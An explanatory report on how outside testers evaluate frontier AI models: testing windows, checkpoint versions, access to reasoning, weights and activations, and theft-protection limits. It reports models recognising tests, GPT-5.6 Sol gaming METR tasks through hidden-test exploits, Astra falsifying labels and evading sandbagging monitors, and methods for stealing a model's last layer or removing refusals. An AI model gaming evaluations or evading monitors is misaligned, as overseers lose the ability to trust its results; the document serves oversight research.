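Apollo's testing of Claude Opus 4.6 is the clearest example of a test that ended without a verdict. Anthropic published a summary that Apollo had co-written and endorsed. Apollo received an early checkpoint on Saturday 24 January 2026 and another the following Monday, and Anthropic released the model on Thursday 5 February. Those dates allow at most eight business days for testing. According to miclchen, Apollo has indicated that its actual testing window was shorter than the dates suggest.

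Apollo's preliminary tests found no egregious misalignment, which is the flagrant pursuit of goals the developer did not intend. However, the model often stated that it might be in a test, which made its good behaviour less informative. Apollo concluded that it could learn little more about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

Apollo expected the experiments to take a significant amount of time to develop, so it decided not to give a formal assessment "at this stage". According to the summary, the testing should not be treated as evidence for or against the model's alignment. Anthropic acknowledged that the work was inconclusive and remained interested in further testing with Apollo.

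*The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), by Apollo Research with the audit organisation AVERI, describes an earlier project that shows what such experiments can involve. Apollo edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3. When researchers removed passages in which o3 considered that it might be in a test, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In another comparison, inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. This kind of experiment requires preparation and permission to edit the model's reasoning. Apollo does not connect the project to the decision on Opus 4.6, so it illustrates the difficulty but does not show which experiments Apollo would have run.

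UK AISI found that Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for the two earlier models. This does not necessarily contradict Apollo's results, because the two groups used different scenarios and a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. When UK AISI showed Opus 4.6 two conversations and asked which was a test, the model chose correctly 80% of the time, more often than either predecessor. After the release, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report in March and thought that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the alignment assessment.

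Apollo's decision is strong evidence that it had too little time for the assessment it wanted to make, but weaker evidence that Anthropic was unwilling to wait. The joint summary doesn't mention Apollo requesting an extension or Anthropic refusing one, and it doesn't cite security as a reason for the schedule. With more time, Apollo might have reached a verdict, but only if it had also had the access its new experiments required.

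### What developers and testers said about the causes

UK AISI received an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 one week before launch. Anthropic said it arranged outside testing on "fairly short notice" and thanked testers for sharing results, "often with a very rapid turnaround". Its wording suggests that the schedule was tight because of planning and release dates rather than protecting the model from theft.

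The company's own staff faced similar pressure a few months later. They used Opus 4.6 to find faults in its own evaluation software and analyse the results "under time pressure". Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could interfere with the tools meant to measure it, but judged the risk small in this case.

Paying customers also had little time. Anthropic's *Behind the model launch* (2026) describes a small group that gets new Claude models "days before the rest of the world". If safety testers, the company's own evaluation staff and selected customers all get very little time, the cause is more likely a crowded release schedule than a security rule aimed at testers.

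Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Opus 4.6* that capabilities were improving faster than Anthropic could maintain its formal testing procedures. As models master the existing tests, evaluators have to build harder ones, so the same number of days of testing may yield less useful evidence with each release.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI gave staff and outside groups only days to evaluate new models, compared with months in the past. Its sources, people familiar with the company's testing, blamed pressure to release models quickly and stay ahead of competitors. Fear of outside testers stealing secrets would not explain why OpenAI's own staff also had less time.

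The published dates support part of that account. METR had seven days with GPT-4.5 in February 2025, whereas red-teaming for GPT-4o lasted months. But METR had two to three weeks with o3 and o4-mini, which came out the same month as the newspaper's report. The reported cuts may have affected some testers more than others.

Later that year METR was more positive about OpenAI. According to Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*, METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said that more access and better evaluation methods had allowed a more meaningful test of GPT-5 than of earlier models.

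None of these accounts cites theft protection as a reason for a short testing period. Security checks might still have delayed the start of some tests without being mentioned. METR's log for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, for example, begins on the day METR gained access, so it would not show any earlier delay from contracts, vetting or technical set-up.

### Whether windows have become shorter

Different organisations run different tests, so comparing the same tester and developer over time is fairer than comparing every entry in the table. METR had five business days each with OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4.5, between 10 and 15 with o3, and at least 15 with GPT-5. It then had nine with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, possibly because the step between models was smaller and METR could build on what it had learned from GPT-5 three months earlier.

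UK AISI had about five business days with Claude Sonnet 4.5, six with Opus 4.5 and three with Opus 4.6. CAISI had one week with each of the two Opus models. Testing was short for all three Anthropic releases, but three releases in five months are too few to show that testing time is steadily declining.

The timing gives little support to the idea that tighter security shortened the tests. Anthropic introduced its major security controls in May 2025, after METR's one-week test of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the testing windows that followed were about as short. METR's longest documented window at OpenAI began in July 2025, the same month the press reported a major security clampdown there. This shows that OpenAI could tighten internal controls and give an outside tester more time in the same period, though one long test doesn't prove that security had no effect.

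The published testing windows may be longer or shorter than typical ones, because many models had outside tests of unknown length. Those tests include METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol and UK AISI's rounds of testing on that model's safeguards. Developers have a reason to publicise long windows and stay quiet about short ones, while testers have a reason to report short ones, since a short deadline helps explain the limits of their results.

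The comparison also ends in July 2026. It covers no Anthropic model released after the company's security push that spring, so it can't show whether those controls affected testing time. According to the published dates for the earlier period, most outside testers had well under 20 business days for testing, both before and after the 2025 security measures.

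## Which versions of a model testers receive

The model an outside tester examines often differs from the one customers later use. It may be an unfinished checkpoint, or the developer may have removed some of its safeguards for the test. Testing an unsuitable version can lead to the wrong conclusion, even when the tester has plenty of time.

### How the version affects the result

Trained refusals and separate filters, also called classifiers, can both make a model look less capable than it is.

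OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, released in September, scored 48.44% in the company's own tests on questions about finding errors in laboratory procedures, or 63.46% after an adjustment for refusals. If that adjustment only leaves out refused questions, Astra refused about 24% of the questions.

Scoring a model only on the questions it answers assumes that it would have done equally well on the ones it refused. A helpful-only version answers those too, but its extra training can also change its abilities slightly. When OpenAI tested predictions of how mutations affect a human protein, the standard Astra scored 0.40 and a helpful-only version scored 0.35. On a test about which animals' cells certain bat coronaviruses can enter, the standard version scored 0.42 and the helpful-only version scored 0.45. A tester who has both versions can use the higher score as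 the better estimate of what the model can do.

Alignment tests need a version with its ordinary training, because they measure what the model tends to do. According to *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, UK AISI saw Astra take malicious actions in simulated environments. It did so up to 12% of the time when it was unclear whether the test allowed internet access. Apollo caught the model falsifying data labels in 0.17% of cases in a simulated research task. Such figures are most useful when they come from the model that customers will get, since a helpful-only version might behave differently.

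Reading the model's reasoning can also help testers tell whether a wrong answer came from a lack of ability or from deliberate failure.

### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it to participants in Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software. UK AISI had already tested an earlier checkpoint. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers two simulated networks that the model had to attack without help.

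The first network, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, from initial exploration to a full takeover. UK AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them. The checkpoint finished all 32 in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. It could not complete the second network, Cooling Tower, which focuses on the technology that runs industrial equipment.

UK AISI then received a newer checkpoint and published the results in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* This version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. No model had completed Cooling Tower before.

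Ten attempts is a small sample. If both checkpoints were equally good at The Last Ones, the later one would still have at least six of the nine successes about 18% of the time. The Cooling Tower result and a broader comparison by the research organisation Epoch AI both make a real improvement more likely.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index. On that index, the version of Mythos that Glasswing participants received was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. The early checkpoint scored very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was only two to three months ahead.

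The difference between versions confused the public debate. Some people argued that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5, and Epoch AI found that some of the benchmark results available at the time came from the early checkpoint. UK AISI's tests show how this confusion could arise, since GPT-5.5 also completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts.

UK AISI's first results were therefore a poor guide to the model Anthropic's partners had. The institute doesn't attribute the use of an older checkpoint to security in either of its posts, and the reason may simply be that testers who start early can't test the finished model. Repeating the most important tests on the final version, as UK AISI did here, reduces the problem, but the corrected results came after partners had access.

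### What developers reported in 2025

In its 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute also asked developers about the deepest access they had given outside testers, and it added information from public documents. Some answers are more reliable than others, and outsiders can't check xAI's.

| Developer and model | Versions that outside testers received | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Early checkpoints and final candidates for release; standard access, access with filters off, and a helpful-only or base model | Entry does not separate survey answers from documents; OpenAI's own post of November 2025 confirms helpful-only access |
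| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Early snapshots for UK AISI and Apollo; no helpful-only version mentioned | Includes Anthropic's published material |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | A preview version with safety filters off | Company's survey answer and technical report |
| xAI, Grok 4 | A helpful-only or base model without filters | Company's survey answer |
| Meta, Llama 4 | None mentioned | No account given |

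The Google DeepMind and xAI entries describe different kinds of access. With Gemini's filters off, testers could see answers a classifier would otherwise have blocked, but the model could still refuse because of its training. A helpful-only version removes those trained refusals too.

The survey also puts helpful-only and base models in one category. A base model has not yet been trained to act as an assistant, so it has not learned to refuse requests, but it may also follow instructions poorly. The entry for Grok 4 does not specify which of the two the testers used.

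xAI also told the institute that it released the same version that went through the final round of safety tests. If so, its testers avoided the kind of gap that affected Mythos Preview.

### OpenAI from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI has published more than the other developers about which model versions it gives testers. It says independent evaluators have tested early checkpoints of its models since GPT-4. By default, the company gives testers versions intended for the public.

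Organisations testing GPT-5 for cyber and biological risks had versions with and without safeguards. Several others could read the raw chain of thought, which OpenAI said helped them find scheming or deliberate underperformance that might not be visible in the answers.

OpenAI also gave a panel of scientists a helpful-only model when it assessed GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a system that carries out tasks for users. The scientists worked through their own biological scenarios and rated how much the model would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice. They would have learned little about the later steps from a version that refused at the first dangerous one.

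METR received a fuller set of versions of GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026. It lists API access to the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought. METR does not define "railfree", but OpenAI later used the word as another name for helpful-only in its biological tests of Astra. OpenAI also gave METR a setup guide for Codex, its coding tool, and updated answers to METR's questions about risk.

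METR had the final checkpoint rather than an outdated model. Its main difficulty was that the model cheated. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it included exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

These attempts caused the wide gap between METR's two estimates of how long a task Sol could complete. Leaving them out gave a third estimate of 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. A less restricted version would not have removed this uncertainty, which came from the tasks and the scoring. METR instead relied partly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI when it judged that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models.

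For GPT-6 Astra, SecureBio tested a pre-release checkpoint, a helpful-only version for biology and two versions with safeguards. OpenAI switched off its filters for the capability tests. SecureBio could therefore measure both the model's capabilities and how often it refused.

Excluding questions it refused, the pre-release checkpoint scored 57.8% on a virology test, the highest result SecureBio has recorded so far. The helpful-only version did well at longer tasks. It reproduced biological AI models from published papers at 83% of their published performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

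According to OpenAI, UK AISI and Apollo tested Astra's alignment, and UK AISI also examined how well monitors could follow its behaviour. Irregular helped with the cyber tests.

OpenAI had meanwhile encrypted Astra's checkpoints and tightened access to them. SecureBio received a helpful-only version, which suggests that these measures did not prevent sensitive outside testing. But the published account of its work has no dates, so SecureBio may have received the model before the new controls took effect.

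### The other developers in 2026

Anthropic's record is less clear. UK AISI had two checkpoints of Mythos Preview. Its posts about them do not mention a helpful-only version or the raw chain of thought, though AISI may have had either. Apollo's work on Claude Opus 4.6 also began with early checkpoints. These cases show that Anthropic let outsiders test unfinished models, but not how far it removed the safeguards.

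Google DeepMind and xAI signed agreements with CAISI in May 2026 that provide for tests before release. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the announcement by CAISI's parent agency, NIST, does not list the model versions each company will supply. The agreements show that the two companies accept government testing, but not whether private testers now get more access than they did in 2025.

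There is some indirect evidence that outsiders had access to Google's and Meta's models. Epoch AI's index includes a cyber benchmark that Irregular developed, on which Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark both scored 0%, according to their safety reports. But a developer can run an outsider's benchmark on its own, so these scores do not prove outside access.

Epoch AI's list also does not specify which versions of Gemini 3 Pro and Muse Spark produced the scores, so the zeros could reflect either refusals or a lack of skill.

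### What government institutes have received

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models. NIST reports that developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards so that it can thoroughly examine national security risks. NIST does not name those developers or give a number. "Frequently" implies that CAISI sometimes tests ordinary versions.

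UK AISI has been more specific about its recent work with OpenAI's models. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (1 December 2026) describes tests of both models and GPT-5.6 Sol with their cyber safeguards disabled. The models had to break into a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which had stronger defences than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted weaknesses.

UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Safeguards were disabled on all three models, so a cyber filter can't explain Sol's failure. But as the institute also points out, the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do.

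The test of GPT-6.2 Astra also helps answer the question of timing that SecureBio's work leaves open. OpenAI announced stronger protection for Astra's weights in August and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so a government institute could still test one of the company's most capable models without its cyber safeguards after the security measures began. UK AISI expects to test other developers' models on Zero Energy in future.

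### Why raw reasoning is becoming less useful

Access to the raw chain of thought helps testers only if the reasoning reflects what the model is doing. METR was glad that OpenAI had not trained GPT-5.6 Sol to make its reasoning look better, because such training might teach a model to hide its intentions. Sol's misbehaviour was fairly open, which METR took as a sign that OpenAI would also have noticed something worse.

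Astra's reasoning is harder for testers to use. OpenAI found that it is often shorter than Sol's and sometimes almost absent, which leaves less to examine. Astra also has much more control over what it writes there. OpenAI told several models to change their reasoning in specific ways, such as avoiding certain words. In reasoning between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5.

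In one example, OpenAI asked Astra a history question and told it to think about anything but the question. Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug by the window in its reasoning, and still answered correctly. A tester reading that reasoning would have learned nothing about how the model reached its answer.

This ability matters most when a model underperforms on purpose. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform and hide that it was doing so, the model could avoid detection even by monitors designed to catch that behaviour. This does not show that Astra deliberately underperforms in ordinary tests, but it gives testers less reason to trust reasoning that looks innocent.

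However, OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could hide the reasoning needed for a difficult problem inside unrelated text. A model can remember a fact without working anything out, so tests of recall may be more exposed to this problem than tests that require many steps. Monitors did much better when they could see the model's actions. In tests where OpenAI told Astra to secretly sabotage its systems, a specialised monitor that saw both reasoning and actions missed almost nothing. Outside testers who run their own tasks can usually record the model's actions too.

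The trend continued with the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses OpenAI's findings that the model showed more signs of recognising tests and was better at evading monitors of its reasoning in some cases. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI has no plan to fix this. In September, OpenAI had written that it would not accept a decline in monitoring beyond a certain limit without new ways to show that its models' good behaviour carries over to new situations.

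The same formal access may reveal less to testers than it did in 2025. A tester who could read GPT-5's reasoning had a fairly good chance of noticing when the model failed on purpose. With Astra, the tester would also want to compare the standard and helpful-only versions, fine-tune the model or study its internal states.

### Whether access has widened

In 2026, OpenAI gave selected testers more ways to study what a model's safeguards would otherwise hide than the public record shows for 2023. It supplied early checkpoints from GPT-4 onwards, and by 2025 it was also providing helpful-only versions and raw reasoning. METR, SecureBio and UK AISI all had versions with fewer safeguards in 2026.

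Testers' access may have changed less than it appears. An early checkpoint can have few safeguards because its safety training is unfinished, so testers in 2023 may already have used fairly unrestricted models. Raw reasoning became important only when reasoning models arrived in late 2024, and testers then needed access to it to do the same job as before.

The evidence doesn't support a firm judgement either way about the other developers. Google DeepMind and xAI each described the access they gave testers for one model in 2025, and both have since agreed to government tests. Anthropic has supplied early checkpoints, but it is unclear whether it has given outsiders helpful-only versions. None of the accounts describes a developer withdrawing a type of version it used to provide, though developers have little reason to announce such a change.

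OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that sensitive access, such as access to helpful-only models or non-public information, requires "strict security measures", which it updates as models and tests change. Its later work with METR, SecureBio and UK AISI is consistent with that requirement.

OpenAI did not specify in the statement which kind of security it meant. When testers work through an API, a helpful-only version mainly creates a risk of misuse, whereas raw reasoning could also help a competitor distil the model. Preventing theft is therefore a plausible reason to restrict raw reasoning in particular, but OpenAI did not give it. OpenAI also did not list the security measures it requires, so it is hard for a small organisation to know in advance whether it could qualify.

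## Access to fine-tuning, weights and internal states

A helpful-only version or the raw chain of thought shows a tester more of what a model will write. Access to fine-tuning, weights or internal states lets the tester change the model or see how it arrives at an answer. Developers have rarely given outsiders this second kind of access to a closed frontier model, and only some of the known reasons concern theft.

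### What each kind of access adds

A language model writes one token at a time. For each token, its layers compute long lists of numbers, called activations, that represent the text so far. The last layer turns these into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The model then converts the scores into probabilities and uses them to pick a token. Ordinary users see only the chosen tokens.

A tester who can see the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next token can tell how likely the model was to write something else. Suppose a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. A tester who can only send queries would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it, but one who has the probabilities can calculate the chance of a short answer directly. The advantage shrinks for long answers because a model can word them in many ways.

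Activations can reveal information that a model represents but leaves out of its output. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that might pander to users' political views. A tester limited to queries can only look for pandering in sample conversations, while one with access to activations can check whether the model's internal states differ between liberal and conservative users. If they don't, the model is unlikely to treat the two groups differently, though the methods are imperfect and a tester may miss a difference that exists.

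Gradients measure how much a small change to the input or the weights would change the output. Testers can use them to find inputs that make the model fail. They work less well for text than for images, because words can't change by tiny amounts, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that prompts written by people are among the most effective attacks on language models. But testers using gradients can also find nonsensical-looking strings that nobody would think to try.

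Fine-tuning alters the weights themselves, so a tester can use it to bring back abilities that safety training has suppressed.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for starting with queries. It considers them the minimum for a useful audit because they show how a system would behave in practice and carry fewer risks than deeper access. An altered model differs from the one customers use, so tests on it are better evidence of what could go wrong than of what usually happens.

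Charnock and colleagues warn that activations and gradients could help someone reconstruct parts of a model's weights. Their main concern about fine-tuning is that a tester's data, or notes on how to get round the safeguards, could leak and help people misuse the model. The risk of theft is therefore a stronger reason for a developer to withhold gradients than to refuse to let testers fine-tune a model on its own servers.

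### What fine-tuning finds that prompts miss

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) took a small open-weight model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, and applied eight methods meant to erase knowledge of biology that could help someone cause harm. They tested 65 models, 64 of their own and one that another team had published. They then compared how well the knowledge could be recovered by five kinds of attack through prompts and by six that altered the weights or internal states.

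The original model correctly answered 70% of the questions on a test of hazardous biology. The most successful erasure method cut this to 26%, about the same as guessing. The best prompt attack raised the score only to 28%, so a tester limited to prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. Altering the model raised the score to 66%.

On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack. UK AISI also contributed prompt attacks that it kept secret from the rest of the team, and fine-tuning matched or beat those on 60 models.

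A single step of fine-tuning raised scores by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight erasure methods. One step is very little time to learn a subject, so the gains suggest that the fine-tuning uncovered biology the models already knew rather than teaching it to them, even though the training texts for these attacks were biology papers.

All the models in the study came from one small original, and a frontier model may respond differently. Adding results from all kinds of tampering to those from other prompt attacks only modestly improved predictions of how much the most damaging prompt attack would recover. In one comparison, the correlation rose from 0.77 to 0.83.

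For a closed model, a fine-tuning test mainly shows what someone could do by stealing the weights or using a fine-tuning service. If the weights stay secure and customers can't fine-tune, the test will probably overstate what customers can get the model to do. Developers may still want a cautious estimate, because they can't know which prompt attacks people will invent later.

### Who has had this access to closed models

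In January 2024, Casper and colleagues wrote that publicly known outside audits of leading closed models had involved only queries and limited documentation. Two years later, Charnock and colleagues still knew of no outsider who had used white-box methods on a closed model. There are some narrower exceptions, mostly involving OpenAI.

OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 through an ordinary commercial service. Che and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which researchers used this access to defeat the model's safeguards with as few as ten training examples. Customers could later fine-tune GPT-4o through Microsoft's cloud. These services show that a developer can offer fine-tuning without handing over the weights, but they may filter the training data, and Charnock and colleagues want testers to have unfiltered fine-tuning.

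Apollo's joint project with OpenAI went beyond ordinary queries in another way, because Apollo could edit o3's written reasoning and observe how the model's behaviour changed. This is still more limited access than being able to read the model's activations.

Government institutes have had deeper access to safeguards. UK AISI reports that Anthropic and OpenAI provided "in-depth model access", including non-public tools and details of safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, government testers could examine prototypes of its protections before they went live. These accounts are good evidence of access to the systems around a model, but they don't establish that either institute could inspect its weights or internal states.

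Anthropic's embedded evaluators are the most likely exception in late 2026, because the company committed to giving them access similar to an employee's. That may include access to activations, depending on which employees Anthropic had in mind.

Developers resisted deeper access well before the security measures of 2025 and 2026. Casper and colleagues point out that Google, while lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, questioned the usefulness of direct access to an AI system's source code, claiming there would always be better ways to check the system's performance. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI attributed its silence about the model's design to competition and safety.

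Testers have also been unclear about which functions would be most useful in a special interface, according to an earlier study of researchers' requirements that Hurel and colleagues cite. A developer that wanted to build one would have had no agreed specification.

### Apollo Research's case for white-box access

In May 2026, Apollo Research argued that querying a model would soon not be enough to test whether it might deceive people or escape their control. Testers need to know when a model has recognised a test, but its chain of thought shows this only if the model writes it down.

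The main evidence comes from Anthropic's tests of its own models. Its staff searched Claude Mythos Preview's activations for signs that the model thought it was being tested. They found unspoken suspicion in 6.5% of cases, while the model expressed suspicion in 0.8%. Another Anthropic analysis, using a method that translates activations into ordinary language, found signs of such suspicion 16% of the time. When Anthropic suppressed the internal representations linked to this suspicion in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some kinds of misaligned behaviour became more common.

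Apollo Research concludes from this that outside testers should get at least the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning access, versions of the model with fewer safeguards, all relevant tools, and activations. It also proposes that if a developer's own staff relied on a method, outside testers should get the equivalent, unless the developer can show that the testers don't need it or can do equally good work another way.

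Equal access is the strongest part of the proposal, because a company that uses activations to judge whether its own test results are reliable can hardly dismiss them as irrelevant to outsiders. The exact percentages matter less, since detection methods can give very different rates and none directly measures a model's thoughts. Apollo has an interest in the outcome because its business is testing models, but most of its evidence comes from a developer.

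One of Apollo's requests would be fairly easy to reconcile with protecting models from theft. It wants developers that can reduce a model's suspicion of being tested to give testers the same control. Testers would only need to adjust a setting and read the resulting text, which would reveal much less about the model's design than raw activations would.

Apollo believes deeper access is compatible with security but would require new infrastructure, such as isolated test environments. It leaves the technical details to future research. Apollo does not accuse any developer of using security as an excuse, so its proposal is better evidence of what access testers lack than of the reasons developers withhold it.

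### How theft protection limited access to token probabilities

The clearest case of anti-theft measures blocking a research method dates from March 2024. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that ordinary customers could learn facts about a closed model's design from its token probabilities.

The method relies on the shape of a model's last layer. That layer multiplies a list of activations, *x*, by a table of weights, *W*, to produce the scores *z*:

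*z* = *Wx*

If *x* contains *h* numbers and the vocabulary contains *l* tokens, *W* has *l* rows and *h* columns. In a large model, *h* is typically a few thousand and *l* can be around 100,000. Once someone has collected *h* independent lists of scores, every further list is therefore a combination of those. Counting the independent lists gives *h*, the width of the model, which is a clue to its total size. The same data also gives *W*, apart from an unknown mathematical transformation.

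"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" (2024) describes how researchers recovered the last layer of each of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 but withheld the number at OpenAI's request, and they chose not to extract that model's last layer. Most of them worked at Google DeepMind, a competitor, yet OpenAI gave them permission in advance and confirmed their results. The researchers then deleted the data. This is the closest documented case to outsiders obtaining a closed model's weights with the developer's consent, although ada and babbage were far from the frontier by then.

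Carlini and colleagues stole only one layer. They saw no obvious way to extend the method to more layers and no immediate practical consequences of the theft.

The attack depended on two functions. One reported the probabilities of the most likely tokens, and the other, called logit bias, let customers raise or lower the score of any token. The researchers warned the affected companies in December 2023, according to their post, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). Google limited the combined use of the two functions after the usual 90-day period, and OpenAI did the same on 3 March 2024. Anthropic did not need to change its service because it had never offered logit bias.

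Users soon noticed the change. In the OpenAI forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now*, one user explained that the function still affected which token the model chose but no longer changed the reported probabilities. The user had relied on it to track the probabilities of particular tokens and asked for another way to do so. In a second thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, a poster reported that customers could now see the 20 most likely tokens instead of five.

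The change therefore helped people who study likely answers but made unlikely answers harder to study. Safety testers often need those unlikely answers, because the behaviour that worries them may be rare. OpenAI had already imposed a similar restriction in 2023, when it stopped giving customers probabilities for the words in their own prompts. Before that, a tester could submit a fixed text and see the probability the model assigned to each word.

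Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) had independently found the same weakness and wanted it left in place. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* showed that a model's possible scores form a kind of signature, which an outsider could use to check whether a company had quietly replaced a model. If the scores changed but the signature didn't, the company had probably changed a hidden prompt or updated only part of the model. If the signature changed too, the company had probably retrained the whole model.

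Finlayson and colleagues concluded that the public benefit of such checks outweighed the harm of the leak to developers. They estimated that obtaining the signature of a model like GPT-3.5 would cost about $2,700 with the probabilities and $16,400 without them. Removing them would therefore make the audit about six times as expensive, which is a serious obstacle for a small research group but not for a rival company.

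Developers kept token probabilities available for some models. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues obtained them for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0, and used 20 of them to work out the number format in which each model computed its scores. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that even the top 20 scores can reveal details of an input that the user never asked about. Both findings give developers another reason to restrict access to token probabilities. Neither paper covers OpenAI's and Google's newest models as of late 2026.

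Unlike most cases, this one combines a known threat, a dated change and a function that researchers lost as a result. The loss was limited, however, and developers could have kept the full function for vetted testers only, since the risk came from offering it to any paying customer.

### The review of gpt-oss

Fear of theft can't explain every refusal to let outsiders fine-tune a model. Before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI tested whether a malicious user could fine-tune it to reach the "High" level of biological or cyber capability in the company's safety policy. OpenAI did the fine-tuning itself and invited outside assessors to review the work.

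The review took several weeks. OpenAI gave the assessors records of the model's test runs and details of the fine-tuning, and asked for structured recommendations. It changed the final procedure in response and published its reasons for rejecting some of the recommendations. The assessors could influence the experiment, but their conclusions depended on results that OpenAI produced.

OpenAI said that such large experiments need infrastructure and expertise "not commonly available outside of major AI labs". Preventing theft would have made little sense as a reason, since the company was about to publish the weights.

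The explanation is plausible for tests on this scale, but less convincing as a reason to rule out all fine-tuning by outsiders. UK AISI staff worked on Che's study, so the basic skills exist outside the companies. That study needed only a small model and short training runs. Testers could do smaller experiments on a frontier model if the developer supplied the computers.

OpenAI hopes to use the same kind of review elsewhere when limits on access or infrastructure make outside testing impractical. This could benefit testers where there would otherwise be no scrutiny, but they would lose out if developers offered reviews in place of tests that outsiders could run.

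### Ways to give deeper access safely

A developer could build a restricted interface that runs a tester's analysis on the real model and returns only approved results. Casper and colleagues describe a version in which testers write their code using a mock model and submit it to run on the real one. Commercial fine-tuning services are a simple precedent, but a general interface is much harder to design. For example, a few weights might be harmless to share, but the results of certain calculations based on those weights could let someone reconstruct the rest. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest a procedure for settling disputes over individual requests.

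On-site testing avoids much of this difficulty, because testers can work flexibly on the developer's own computers. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities on a similar principle, with more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. On-site testing requires travel and staff time, and small organisations would struggle to send people to several companies. It may become more important if developers move their models onto isolated networks. Anthropic's embedded evaluators are a step towards on-site testing.

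Under both approaches, testers could still learn secrets and remember them after they leave. Casper and colleagues respond that employees may be the greater risk, since AI companies constantly recruit each other's researchers. Contracts, training and conflict-of-interest rules could make outside testers about as trustworthy as staff. But Charnock and colleagues point out that an organisation that tests models for several companies could unintentionally pass knowledge between them. That risk is a stronger reason to limit what each tester sees than to refuse access altogether.

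Secure enclaves and related tools would reduce the need for trust, but they are not yet efficient enough for routine work on very large models. In March 2026, CAISI agreed to study this kind of technology with OpenMined, a non-profit that makes software for analysing data its users can't see. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), the aim is to test AI systems while keeping the model, the data or the test confidential. The technology could therefore protect a government's test questions from a developer, as well as the developer's weights from the government.

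The announcement doesn't name any frontier model or developer that will take part, and NIST's news up to December 2026 lists no results from the project. The cost of using such tools at full scale is unknown. For the simpler options, Charnock and colleagues expect the main burden to fall on the developer's staff, who may lack the time or experience to set up the necessary safeguards. A company in the middle of a major security push may have even fewer people to spare, which could delay deeper access even if nobody has decided against it.

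## Open-weight models as the material for independent research

Outsiders who want to study a model's internals without asking permission use open-weight models. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't recall the copies.

### What downloaded weights allow

A researcher who runs a model can record its activations at any layer, then change some of them and see how the output changes. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers gave the model the words "The truth is the" and set three values in a middle layer to a high number. The model then produced a word with the opposite meaning, such as "lie" instead of "truth". An experiment like this one shows that certain activations help cause an answer, whereas a recording can only show that they accompany it.

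Access to the weights also lets researchers retrain a model, which Che and colleagues did to recover knowledge of biology that had supposedly been erased. Some users remove a model's refusals altogether, a practice known as abliteration.

A downloaded model also stays the same, so another team can repeat an experiment years later, but the provider of a closed model can change or retire it. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) examined 74,029 papers on language processing published since 2018. Of the 20,575 that used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, 71.6% relied on at least one version that its provider had retired or scheduled for retirement by June 2026. About a third used a version that had already been shut down. For 1,348 papers, every closed model they used had been shut down, so nobody can rerun those experiments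 through an official service.

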